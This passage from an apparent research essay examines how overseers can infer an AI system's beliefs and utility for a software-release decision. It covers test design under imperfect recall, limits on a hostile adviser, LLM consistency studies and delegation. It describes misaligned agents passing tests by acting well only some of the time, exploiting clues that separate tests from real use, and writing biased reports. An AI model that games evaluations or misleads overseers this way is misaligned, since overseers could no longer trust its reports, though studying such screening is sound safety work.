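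A system can tailor its choices to a test only if it notices that it is being tested. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models often notice, but think this threatens their results less than most, because the models had to perform the task they chose and it was far from obvious which choice was "right". A release decision offers less protection, because the overseer's preferred answer is easy to guess and the choice has no further consequences in a staged test.

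### Hiding which choice is real

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) note that a test is worthless if a strategic agent can recognise it, and ask what an overseer could achieve by making the test and the real task indistinguishable. An overseer can run fresh copies of an AI system, none of which remembers what the others did. The agent then has *imperfect recall*, meaning that it knows the rules but not whether it is in the first test, the tenth test or the real task.

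In the model, the agent chooses between a good action and a bad one. If the overseer deploys it, the good action gains them G and the bad one costs them 1. A misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. Everyone gets zero if the overseer does not deploy. The agent cannot tell the occasions apart, so it must take the good action with the same probability, p, every time. If the overseer runs N tests and deploys only after N good actions, the misaligned agent expects

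pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p].

An agent that always behaved well would pass and then have to take the action it dislikes. One that never behaved well would never be deployed. Its best choice lies between the two, at

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

For an agent with R = 4, this gives:

| Number of tests | Probability of the good action each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 40% |
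| 5 | 0.67 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.4% |

With more tests, the misaligned agent behaves better in each one but has more opportunities to reveal that it is misaligned. Chen and colleagues prove that its chance of passing falls towards zero, while an aligned agent always passes.

If G is larger than 1/R, the overseer can do even better by deploying a misaligned agent that behaves well enough. With R = 4 and G = 1, an agent that took the good action 80 per cent of the time would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to them. They could promise to deploy any agent whose share of good actions in a long series of tests was just under 80 per cent. A misaligned agent would then behave well at about that rate, both in the tests and in real use. Unlike catching misaligned agents, this works only if the overseer can bind themselves to the promise. Otherwise they would want to deploy such an agent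 even after a poor result, and an agent that foresaw this would have no reason to behave well.

The agent may see clues about whether it is in a test or in real use. Screening still works with enough tests, provided that every clue the agent could see in real use also appears in the tests with at least some minimum probability. An agent with R = 4 cannot profitably take the good action more than 80 per cent of the time after every clue, so after at least one clue it takes the bad action at least a fifth of the time. Repeated tests will eventually reveal this. An overseer who cannot remove the clues to real use should therefore imitate them in the tests. A clue that the overseer cannot imitate, such as live traffic from millions of users, would defeat the method.

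If the agent remembers its tests, the overseer can randomise how many there are. This also works in the limit if the overseer can commit to the plan. Without commitment, the tests add nothing, because the plan sometimes requires deploying an agent that would certainly act badly if misaligned, and an overseer with serious doubts would back out.

According to Chen and colleagues, the overseer must be able to simulate the task and judge the agent's action in the simulation, and the action must matter to the agent only in real use. They suspect the most valuable tasks, which involve long plans, may be the hardest to simulate and judge. For release decisions, the overseer could use old software whose faults they already know, as long as the system does not recognise it.

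The model also assumes that both types of agent know which action is good. A system that shares the overseer's utility but assigns a much lower prior probability to a fault might release faulty software in good faith, and the overseer would reject it along with the saboteurs. Imperfect recall can make a strategic system's choices informative again, but the overseer still needs other methods to separate the system's beliefs from its utility.

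### Limiting what a hostile adviser can do

In *Friend or Foe*, the designer never learns whether the AI is aligned, but limits the damage a misaligned AI can do by choosing which attributes of each case the AI sees. The AI reports how those attributes relate to the outcome, and the designer takes the best action given the report. A misaligned AI can lie, but the designer would detect any lie that contradicts what they already know, including the overall rate of the outcome and how common each attribute is.

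To apply this idea to the release decision, suppose the overseer has 1,000 pieces of software, knows that 200 are faulty and would otherwise hold all 1,000. They let the AI system see one attribute, whether a piece is written in a rare programming language, which is true of 50 pieces. At best, all 50 are safe, the system reports this, and the overseer gains 50 by releasing them. At worst, all 50 are faulty, the system reports that they are safe, and the overseer loses 400. The overseer will hold the other 950 whatever the system reports, because at least 150 of them must be faulty, and 150/950 is above one-ninth. Showing the system the attribute is worthwhile only if the overseer gives the worst case a weight below one-ninth.

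A hostile AI has more room to lie when the known rate is closer to the rate at which the designer would change their action. In the paper's example, 40 per cent of patients need a treatment that is worth +1 to those who need it and −1 to those who do not. The designer reveals an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. If everyone who needs treatment is in the smaller group, an honest AI earns the designer 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known total of 40 per cent, so the designer treats the larger group and loses 0.6 per patient.

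An attribute that isolates just under 20 per cent of patients limits both the gain and the loss to about 0.2. The designer should use the 40 per cent split if they give the worst case a weight below one-third, the split of just under 20 per cent if the weight is between one-third and one-half, and no attribute if it is above one-half.

The method can work even if the AI recognizes that it is being tested, and even if an overseer could not work out its preferences from its choices. But it needs accurate historical rates, which an overseer may lack for a new kind of software. It also assumes that the designer knows how common each attribute is and makes the final decision. A system with permission to release the software itself could ignore the limits on its advice.

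## What have tests on language models found?

Several research groups have given a language model the same case twice, asking once for a probability and once for a decision, and checked whether the two answers were consistent. If they are, the overseer has a measure of the system's beliefs that is separate from its choices, and can use it to work out the system's utility. Most of these experiments are about medical diagnosis, where missing an illness corresponds to releasing faulty software.

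### Does the reported probability cover what the decision reveals?

Yamin and colleagues set two conditions that a reported probability must meet if it is the belief behind a model's decisions. The first is that, among cases with the same report, the decision must carry no further information about the truth. In the release decision this means

P(faulty | report, action) = P(faulty | report).

Suppose an AI system rounds its reports to one decimal place. It puts the probability of a fault at 0.077 when software passes the original test suite, and at 0.14 when software passes the weaker suite. It reports 0.1 both times but releases the software only in the first case. Among software with a report of 0.1, the pieces it releases are therefore faulty less often than the pieces it holds, so its decisions reflect information that its reports leave out.

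This condition requires no assumption about the system's utility except that it depends only on the action and the state. The evidence can then affect an action's expected utility only by changing the system's belief. Once that belief is fixed, any remaining variation in the system's choices is noise, which cannot be related to whether the software is faulty. If utility could also vary with the evidence, it could explain every record without any reference to beliefs.

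The second condition is that choices must shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. With only two actions, the share of software that the system holds back must either always rise or always fall. A saboteur that releases more software as faults become more likely passes, because the test doesn't require the system to prefer a particular action in each state.

Yamin and colleagues prove that when both conditions hold, some "near-rational" agent with the reported beliefs would produce exactly the same data. Such an agent may fall short of maximising expected utility, for example by choosing with some randomness or by giving up some expected utility to stay close to a default policy.

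The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks (heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in infants), with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. The models could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. A statistical test found that decisions carried information beyond the model's report in all 16 combinations of model and task. To judge how much, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the report alone, then from the report and the decision together.

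| Model | Average fall in prediction error from adding the decision | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

On the second condition, nine combinations showed a clear shift in one direction, six were also compatible with no shift between some levels of belief, and one, Llama on fever, violated the condition.

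Rounding or random variation in the reports would produce the extra information even if a model was hiding nothing. Another result matters more for choices between inspections. The researchers checked the martingale property by comparing a model's probability of an illness with the average implied by its own answers about one further fact. The gap was typically much larger than for a statistical model trained on the data, and doing well on the decision tests did not guarantee a small gap. An agent that gets this average wrong may also misjudge what an inspection is worth, so a system could make sensible release decisions and still choose its inspections badly.

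### Bets that contradict the stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, got much worse results from seven older models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model for the probability of events in 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave it an imaginary $100 and a market's odds, and told it to bet so as to maximise either expected money or the expected logarithm of money. Under the logarithmic rule, the best stake on an event is a share

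(p − m)/(1 − m)

of the bettor's capital, where p is the bettor's probability and m, which must be lower, is the market's. If the market put the chance of a fault at 0.2, an AI system that believed 0.5 should stake $37.50 on a fault.

Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in a majority of cases. Under the logarithmic rule, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been. The stronger models could do the arithmetic, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin. The models' bets weren't random either, because each model mostly chose the same side under both rules.

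Part of the mismatch may come from the set-up. The betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate again, so it may have bet on a different belief than the one it had stated. When a belief is close to the market's odds, a small change in it is enough to switch the side the model bets on. The sample prompt also illustrates the logarithmic rule with a bet on "Yes", which may have pulled models toward that side.

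The same study used 767 patient records to test how models update their probabilities. Pal and colleagues showed a model some of a patient's measurements and then the rest. Each time, they took its chance of answering "T" for diabetic rather than "F" as its probability that the patient had diabetes. They also asked it how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been. The typical gap between the actual and calculated probabilities (the square root of the average squared difference) ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability predicted the diagnosis less well after the model had seen all the measurements than when it had seen only some.

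This is weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than it looks. A Bayesian who has to answer "T" or "F" and wants to be right will say "T" whenever it believes diabetes is more likely than not. With a belief of 0.6, it would say "T" every time, and the researchers would record its belief as 1. They had tried asking for a probability instead, but the models often refused to give one.

In a third test, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model should be more likely to stick to answers it is more confident in. The average rank correlation between confidence and sticking to an answer was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.04 for Llama with the same measure of confidence. On short factual questions, Llama's correlation was −0.89, so it was more likely to give up answers it was more confident in.

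*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a related failure when wrong answers carried a penalty. The models reported useful levels of confidence but mostly kept answering even when the penalty was high. They lost much more than they would have by abstaining whenever their reported confidence was too low. An AI system like this would give the overseer a fair estimate of the chance of a fault, then release the software even when that chance was too high.

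### One belief behind sixteen answers

A newer study suggests that the strongest models have become more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat the belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that every answer reflects with some noise. They asked nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. Three questions asked for a probability in some form and 13 asked for a decision. If z is the hidden belief, the chance of choosing "yes" in decision j follows

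log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z, with βⱼ above zero.

Smolin and Wilder fitted these numbers on some cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from a model's probability reports and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions from a single reported probability achieved more than 90 per cent of the above-chance success of predictions from all the other answers together.

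A model can have high concordance without following the payoffs it is given. For example, a system told to act whenever a probability exceeds 10 per cent might always wait for 20 per cent, making its choices perfectly predictable but wrong. Smolin and Wilder therefore posed each decision in three equivalent ways. They told the model to act above a probability of 1/(r + 1), told it that missing a real event was r times as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that would win r points or lose one. When r is 9, all three imply acting above 10 per cent. Weaker models started acting at different probabilities depending on the wording, often requiring a higher probability before betting. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the stated thresholds, whatever the wording.

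Pal and colleagues may have found so much inconsistency because their models were weaker and their test was stricter. They counted every bet on the wrong side of the market's odds as a failure, whereas a model can score well on concordance just by betting more readily as its belief rises.

### What do the decisions imply about utility?

Once there is a usable report of a system's belief, its decisions can reveal its utility. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same four medical tasks and the same models as in their study of reported beliefs. They asked for a probability and a decision separately, then found the costs of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the decisions. Their *discrete-choice model* allows for random variation. The chance of action a is proportional to

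exp(−expected cost of a),

with the expectation taken under the reported probability. Only the ratios between the costs have a meaning, so for the overseer in the release decision the fitted ratio of a missed fault to a false alarm should be close to 8.

The researchers also asked each model what costs it was using. The table gives the share of decisions that would have been optimal under each set of costs.

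| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

All the models exaggerated how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. The comparison favored the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Some models were also easy to fit because they deferred almost every time, which a deferral cost near zero explains, but that fit reveals little about the other costs. Even so, an overseer who asked GPT-5 with minimal reasoning for its utility and believed the answer would have correctly predicted fewer than a quarter of its decisions.

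These findings all depend on the system reporting the probability it acts on. Suppose the odds it reports for a fault are always a quarter of the odds it acts on. If its prior is 0.5 and its loss is 2, it reports 0.2, and the fitted loss comes out as 8. An overseer whose own prior is 0.2 and whose loss is 8 would wrongly conclude that the system shares both. Yamin and colleagues found that random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent changed the main cost ratios by at most 2.5 per cent. That check doesn't cover a constant distortion, which wouldn't average out as random errors do.

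Smolin and Wilder's stated thresholds can help detect this kind of distortion. If the overseer told this system to hold software with more than a 10 per cent chance of a fault, it would start holding software at a reported probability of only 2.7 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the stated thresholds, which is evidence against such a distortion. This doesn't rule out deliberate misreporting, because a system could also apply the threshold to the false probability it reports.

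A developer may not be able to reliably change a model's utility by stating a new one. When the researchers put specific costs into the prompt, the fitted cost ratios usually moved toward them, but some moved too far and others went the wrong way. The ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning.

To separate belief errors from misaligned preferences, Yamin and colleagues simulated an agent with a model's reported beliefs and fitted costs. They then calculated how much the total loss would fall if they replaced either the costs with the desired ones or the beliefs with accurate probabilities. The effects of the two corrections need not add up to the effect of making both. For the system with a prior of 0.5 and a loss of 2, correcting either difference alone would make its decisions worse.

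The researchers compared these predictions with what happened when they changed the prompt. For prompts that stated costs, the predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model seemed to have adopted, but this overstates how well the method predicts, because they fitted those costs to the decisions made after the change.

Prompts that stated an accurate probability seem to have changed more than the models' beliefs. If only beliefs had changed, the simulation should have predicted the improvement, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the simulation let the costs change too. Models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, even when the number was the model's own estimate, as if the cost of deferring had risen.

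That is a problem for the base-rate method, which works only if the system's utility stays the same when the overseer states a rate. A release test that doesn't let the system defer might avoid the largest change, but the overseer would need to check this, for instance by putting the system's own reported probability into the prompt for the original software as well.

### Is it right to call these beliefs?

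Some people object to using the word "belief" for language models. Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) is a comic dialogue in which a speaker tries to present a study of models' medical decisions. The audience protests that models are "just patterns of activation" and rejects each substitute the speaker offers for "belief", from "subjective distributions" to "pseudo-probability vectors". The speaker answers that attributing beliefs to people is uncertain too, because the beliefs they report depend on how researchers ask, often break the rules of probability, and do not always explain what they do.

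Hullman said in the comments that she was not recommending casual use of the word "belief". She said it is the standard technical term for a probability distribution in a decision problem, and that nobody minds when theorists apply it to an idealised agent. One reader replied that "belief" invites the public to think of a model as a person, whereas the other terms have only technical flaws. Another compared such research to the economist John Rust's 1987 study of a man who decided when to replace bus engines. Rust looked for the rule behind the man's decisions without asking him about it.

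The speaker's reply addresses only the objection that models cannot have beliefs because their answers vary with the question. People's answers vary too, so the same reasoning would mean that people have no beliefs. But the reply gives no positive reason to attribute beliefs to a model. Smolin and Wilder's evidence does, at least for strong models and in the limited sense that one number predicts many different answers. By the same standard, the evidence that their weakest models have beliefs is poor. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still refuse to call the number a belief.

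In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) looked inside the models using probes, simple classifiers that read from a network's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. Changing the activity along the directions the probes identified reliably changed the models' behaviour, though the probes' readings were only moderately coherent. They argue that this fits some philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, on which having a belief means having a state that plays the right role.

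An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute to predict releases, but does need to decide whether a belief belongs to the AI system as a whole or to a single copy of it. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of one AI system could therefore reach different beliefs about the same software before either had seen an inspection. The overseer would have to test many copies and treat the system's prior as a range, or get the decision and the report from the same copy and accept that one may influence the other.

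### How a full test might work

None of these studies has a model choose between inspections, or say what it would give up for one, and then compares the answer with a particular person's prior and utility. In the kidney disease task, the models decided whether to test a patient, but they received no result to use. The models in Akke and colleagues' biochemical searches chose real experiments, but the researchers compared the models' beliefs with a Bayesian standard, not with a human overseer's beliefs.

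Such a study could be modelled on the release decision. Researchers would choose old software whose faults they already know, and give the overseer and fresh copies of the AI system the same file on it. Each would choose between inspection B and a chance of getting inspection A, knowing that they would get no inspection if the chance failed. Each would also commit to an action for every possible result. Researchers would vary the chance of getting A instead of charging a fee, so they wouldn't have to find a fee that means the same to a person and a machine. A is worth 0.288 to the overseer and B is worth 0.16, so the overseer should prefer B to a 0.3 chance of A, but should prefer a 0.9 chance of A to B.

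The researchers would then repeat both questions with software drawn from a batch with a known fault rate of 0.2, and again with a rate of 0.5. If the agents gain 1 from a safe release and agree about how reliable the inspections are, six choices separate four kinds of agent:

| Agent | Original software | Known rate of 0.2 | Known rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer: prior 0.2, loss 8 | B, then A | B, then A | Always B |
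| Different prior: 0.5, loss 8 | Always B | B, then A | Always B |
| Different utility: prior 0.2, loss 2 | Always A | Always A | B, then A |
| Both different: prior 0.5, loss 2 | B, then A | Always A | B, then A |

"B, then A" means the agent chooses B when the chance is 0.3 and A when it is 0.9. The last agent makes the same choices as the overseer on the original software, where its two differences from the overseer cancel out, but not on the drawn software. An agent that ignored the stated rates would make the same choices in all three columns, but none of these four agents does.

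A system could match the overseer's six choices and still have a quite different loss or prior. At a known rate of 0.2, "B, then A" fits any loss from about 3.9 to 10. Using chances of 0.5 and 0.6 would narrow that range to between 7.4 and 8.4, and would put the prior for the original software between 0.18 and 0.22. The options would then be nearly equal in value, so the researchers would need many copies of the system, and a way to tell a real preference from a habit of picking the first option.

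The researchers should also run a ranked-pair check first and limit each inspection result to one line. For the drawn software, they could ask one group of copies to use the overseer's payoffs, stated in Smolin and Wilder's three ways, and let another group use their own. If the first group failed to follow the stated payoffs, a misunderstanding of the task could explain the second group's choices just as well as a different utility could.

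Hullman's point also applies to the overseer, who may not act on their stated prior of 0.2, so the researchers should infer both agents' priors from the same choices. Yamin and colleagues note that asking a person for a belief can change what the person does next. They avoid this problem with models by asking in separate conversations, but people remember earlier questions. The overseer should therefore make the choices first and state a probability afterwards, and repeated questions should use different pieces of software.

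Before trusting the results, the researchers could run the whole procedure on models they had instructed or trained to behave like each row of the table, without telling the analysts which model was which. If the analysts could not recover the priors and losses the researchers had put in, they would have no reason to believe the procedure's answer about a system whose prior and utility nobody knows.

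## What follows if the two want the same thing but believe different things?

Suppose the overseer has established that the AI system shares their utility, +1 for a safe release and −8 for a faulty one, but that its prior probability of a fault is 0.5, while theirs is 0.2. They agree on how reliable each inspection is. The system will hold back some software that the overseer would release. The difference in priors also affects which evidence the system wants the overseer to see, how hard it investigates and which decisions the overseer can safely leave to it.

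### What each expects evidence to do to the other

A Bayesian can expect evidence to move someone else's belief in a particular direction on average, though not their own. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove that when two Bayesians know their priors differ, each expects a more informative experiment, in Blackwell's sense, to bring the other's average belief closer to their own prior.

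Suppose both agents will see the reading from inspection A. The overseer's probability of a fault will be 0.070 after a clear reading and 0.646 after a warning. The system expects a warning 41.5 per cent of the time, against the overseer's 22.6 per cent. By its reckoning, the overseer's average will be

0.585 × 0.070 + 0.415 × 0.646 ≈ 0.31.

The overseer can make the same calculation about the system, and expects its probability to fall.

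| Evidence both will see | Overseer's average posterior, as the system expects it | System's average posterior, as the overseer expects it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Noisy copy of A | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Inspection A | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Perfect test | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Both also expect A to reduce their disagreement. Their probabilities now differ by 0.30. The system expects the gap after A to average 0.19, and the overseer expects 0.18. A particular result can still widen the gap. For example, a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2 would put the overseer at one-third and the system at two-thirds, a gap of 0.33.

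Suppose the overseer expects 10 bugs, the system expects 30, and the overseer will update by taking a weighted average of its old estimate and a new reading, with a weight of 0.4 on the reading. The system expects the reading to be 30 on average, so it expects the overseer's estimate to move to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18. A more informative reading would get more weight, so the system would expect it to move the estimate further toward 30.

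The theorem always holds when there are two states, but it needs two conditions when there are more. First, the ratio of one agent's prior to the other's must not switch between rising and falling as the states go from best to worst. Second, it must be possible to rank the results so that a worse result is always stronger evidence for a worse state. Kartik and colleagues give a counterexample that applies well to software. Suppose the system is almost sure that the software is safe, while the overseer is almost sure that it has a fault, either slight or serious. A scanner reveals only whether there is a slight fault. The system expects the scanner to find nothing, and knows that the overseer would then conclude that the fault was serious. It therefore expects the scanner to move the overseer further from the system's view.

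### Is a willingness to disclose a good sign?

The theorem suggests that a system's eagerness to show its overseer evidence is not a sign that it shares the overseer's beliefs, because an agent with a very different prior expects the evidence to move the overseer's beliefs toward its own.

A system with the overseer's utility but a prior of only 0.05 would release the software untested, while the overseer would hold it. If the overseer saw A's reading, they would release after "clear", and the system values that change at 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.27 × 8 = 0.747. A system with the overseer's own prior would value it at only 0.288, so the overconfident system has a stronger incentive to disclose the reading.

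A system's reluctance to let the overseer see a reading can also mislead. The system with a prior of 0.5 agrees with the overseer's default, which is to hold the software. A clear reading from A would lead the overseer to release it, when the system would still see a 23 per cent chance of a fault. Overall, the system expects to lose 0.63 if the overseer sees the reading, so it would rather they didn't, even though it expects the reading to raise their probability of a fault on average. The overseer releases the software if their probability falls below one-ninth, and this can happen after a clear reading even if their probability rises on average.

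If the test is conclusive, however, either system would want the overseer to see the result, because two agents with the same utility want the same action once they know the state. The saboteur would not want the overseer to see it, because the overseer would then release only safe software, which the saboteur likes less than the 0 it gets while the overseer holds everything. If a system wants to withhold a free test that it accepts as conclusive, its utility probably differs from the overseer's.

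Agreeing to a conclusive test proves much less. A system that shares the overseer's prior of 0.2 but gains 1 from every release, safe or faulty, would prefer a conclusive test to none, because the overseer would then release 80 per cent of the software instead of nothing. It would do better still by writing its own reports, clearing all the safe software and half of the faulty software. A cleared piece would then have a one-ninth chance of a fault, just low enough for the overseer to release it. The overseer would release 90 per cent of the software and get 0.8 − 0.1 × 8 = 0, no more than without reports, even if they knew exactly how the system wrote them.

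Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI that shares the human's prior and sees the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. The human wants to guess as many answers correctly as possible, while the AI wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are independent, the AI's best reporting rule leaves the human no better off than guessing from the prior. If the answers are related, the human can gain, but by at most half of what they would have scored alone. A shared prior therefore does little to protect an overseer from an informed system that wants something else.

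Kartik and colleagues also examine who volunteers for a test. In their model, a seller has private information about a product's quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Sellers with good enough information pay for a test, and the rest decline. A more informative test attracts fewer sellers, at least in the stable equilibria, because the seller who barely finds the test worthwhile is grouped with better sellers and expects a more accurate test to reveal the difference between them. If an overseer offers a more probing inspection to systems that care about their ratings, more of them could refuse, including some that would have accepted an easier one.

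### How hard the system investigates

If p is an agent's prior probability of a fault, a perfect test is worth 1 − p to an agent that would otherwise hold and 8p to one that would otherwise release. The test is worth most when p is one-ninth, where the agent is indifferent between holding and releasing. It is worth 0.8 to the overseer, 0.85 to a system with a prior of 0.15, and 0.5 to a system with a prior of 0.5.

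Suppose the effort of a thorough investigation reduces the system's payoff by 0.82 but doesn't affect the overseer's. A system with the overseer's prior would hold the software without investigating. The system with a prior of 0.15 would investigate and release the software if it was safe. That is worth 0.8 to the overseer, who therefore does better with the system that disagrees with them.

Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, work out how much disagreement is best when the agent can also choose what to look for. The agent pays a cost proportional to the expected fall in entropy. Its task is to say which of two states is true, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An agent that thinks one state is more likely concentrates on getting that state right and neglects the other. If the principal, the person delegating, gives the likelier state a probability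 of m, the best agent gives it

√m / (√m + √(1 − m)).

In odds, this is the square root of the principal's odds. A principal who thinks it 4 to 1 that the software is safe should choose an agent that thinks it is 2 to 1, whatever the cost of information. Their formulas give these results at one such cost (λ ≈ 0.46, where λ is the price of reducing entropy by one unit):

| Agent's prior for "safe" | Safe software judged correctly | Faulty software judged correctly | Correct overall, by the principal's prior of 0.8 |
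|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 98% | 56% | 90.0% |
| 0.67 | 96% | 79% | 92.3% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

The agent in the middle row wrongly rejects a little more safe software than the agent with the principal's prior, but catches far more faults. The agent in the last row investigates most, but its judgements are too far from the principal's priorities for the extra work to benefit her. An agent can even be so biased that it does harm despite investigating: if the principal's prior is 0.7, agents with priors between about 0.15 and 0.25 learn something, but she would do better to act on her own prior than to rely on them.

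This benefit depends on the overseer not bearing the cost of learning. If the overseer paid for the computing time and the system counted the whole cost, a system with the overseer's prior would investigate exactly as much as the overseer wanted. The disagreement also has to go in the right direction. In the release decision, the system with a prior of 0.5 is further from one-ninth than the overseer is, so it has less reason to investigate. Extra effort does not show that the system has a different prior, because Ilinov and colleagues show that a suitable difference in utility would have the same effect.

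Agents with different priors can also have the same reason to investigate. A system with a prior of 0.1 would release untested software, but it and the overseer would each give up 0.8 for a perfect test. Similarly, Vaccari's two people, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3 for the first of two states, would each give up 0.1 for the better clue before seeing the weak one. Their reasons to check further differ only once they have seen the weak clue, and if it had favoured the second state, those reasons would have been reversed.

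This can move their beliefs further apart. Suppose that getting the better clue lowers the payoff by 0.1 and that this clue contradicts a weak clue for the first state. The first person doesn't get the better clue and ends up giving the first state a probability of 0.78, while the second gets it and ends up at 0.14. The gap between them grows from 0.40 to 0.64, although both could have seen the same evidence and both updated correctly. An overseer who saw a system stop gathering evidence early and grow more confident might suspect biased updating when the system had only judged that more evidence was not worth the effort.

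### When should the overseer delegate?

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, say that a principal *values* an agent if, in every decision problem, she expects at least as much utility from letting the agent choose as from any option she could pick herself. If the two share a utility function, a theorem from 2021 by Dorst and colleagues shows that this is equivalent to *total trust*:

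E[X | the agent's expectation of X is at least t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t, where E is the principal's own expectation. On learning that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must expect at least t as well.

Suppose only the system will see A's reading. If it had the overseer's prior, the overseer would totally trust it, because its posterior would be what theirs would have been. With a prior of 0.5, it puts the probability of a fault at 0.88 after a warning. On learning this, the overseer would go only to 0.65, so they do not totally trust it. There must then be decisions they should not hand over. Some appear when the loss from a faulty release varies and the system shares the overseer's view of each loss:

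| Loss from a faulty release | Overseer decides without a test | System decides after seeing A |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

With a loss of 3.5, the system holds everything, even after a clear reading. With a loss of 0.4, it holds after a warning the overseer would have thought too weak to matter. But for losses between about 0.55 and 3.3, the overseer expects to do better by delegating. If all their decisions have losses in that range, the system's prior is no obstacle to delegating. The overseer would do better still by seeing the reading themselves, so the case for delegating assumes they can't or don't have time.

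Limiting the range of problems can make an agent worth delegating to even when the principal disagrees with its estimates. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain. The agent will put the chance at 60 or 40 per cent. She believes it is much too cautious, because she thinks it always rains when the agent says 60 and never when it says 40. She will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by leaving the decision to the agent as by making it without the agent's estimate. At a price of 0.9, the agent refuses the bet even when its estimate is 60 per cent, whereas she would accept if she knew that estimate. But without it she would have refused too, so delegating leaves her no worse off.

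Delegating every decision requires far more if the agent's utility may also differ. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, given a rich enough set of options and an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and utility, the principal values the agent only if learning those beliefs and utility would bring her preferences into line with the agent's. Their proof covers only Bayesians who maximise expected utility. They add that a capable agent may face different decisions from those its principal would have faced. For example, a system that can update millions of devices at once has options that a cautious overseer never had. The overseer might trust its judgement on every problem and still not want it to face the new ones.

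### Must rational agents share a prior?

So far we have used the overseer's prior as the standard. Judged by the system's prior, though, the overseer underestimates the risk. To call the system's prior a fault, we would need a further argument that one prior is more rational than the other, or at least that it is irrational for the two to differ.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, offers such an argument. An agent's prior came from somewhere, and the agent can have beliefs about where. Hanson represents these with a *pre-prior*, q, which covers both the state of the world and which agents end up with which priors. His *pre-rationality* condition is that

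q(E | the priors that everyone received) = pᵢ(E)

for every event E, where pᵢ is the agent's own prior. Learning which priors everyone received should leave the agent with exactly the prior it has.

Suppose a random seed used in training gave the AI system its prior of 0.5, and another seed would have given it 0.2. Under the condition, the system must think a fault has a probability of 0.5 if the first seed came up and 0.2 if the second did, which makes the seed evidence about the software. But if the system accepts that the seed had nothing to do with the software, the two probabilities must be equal. It therefore can't keep both its prior and this account of where the prior came from.

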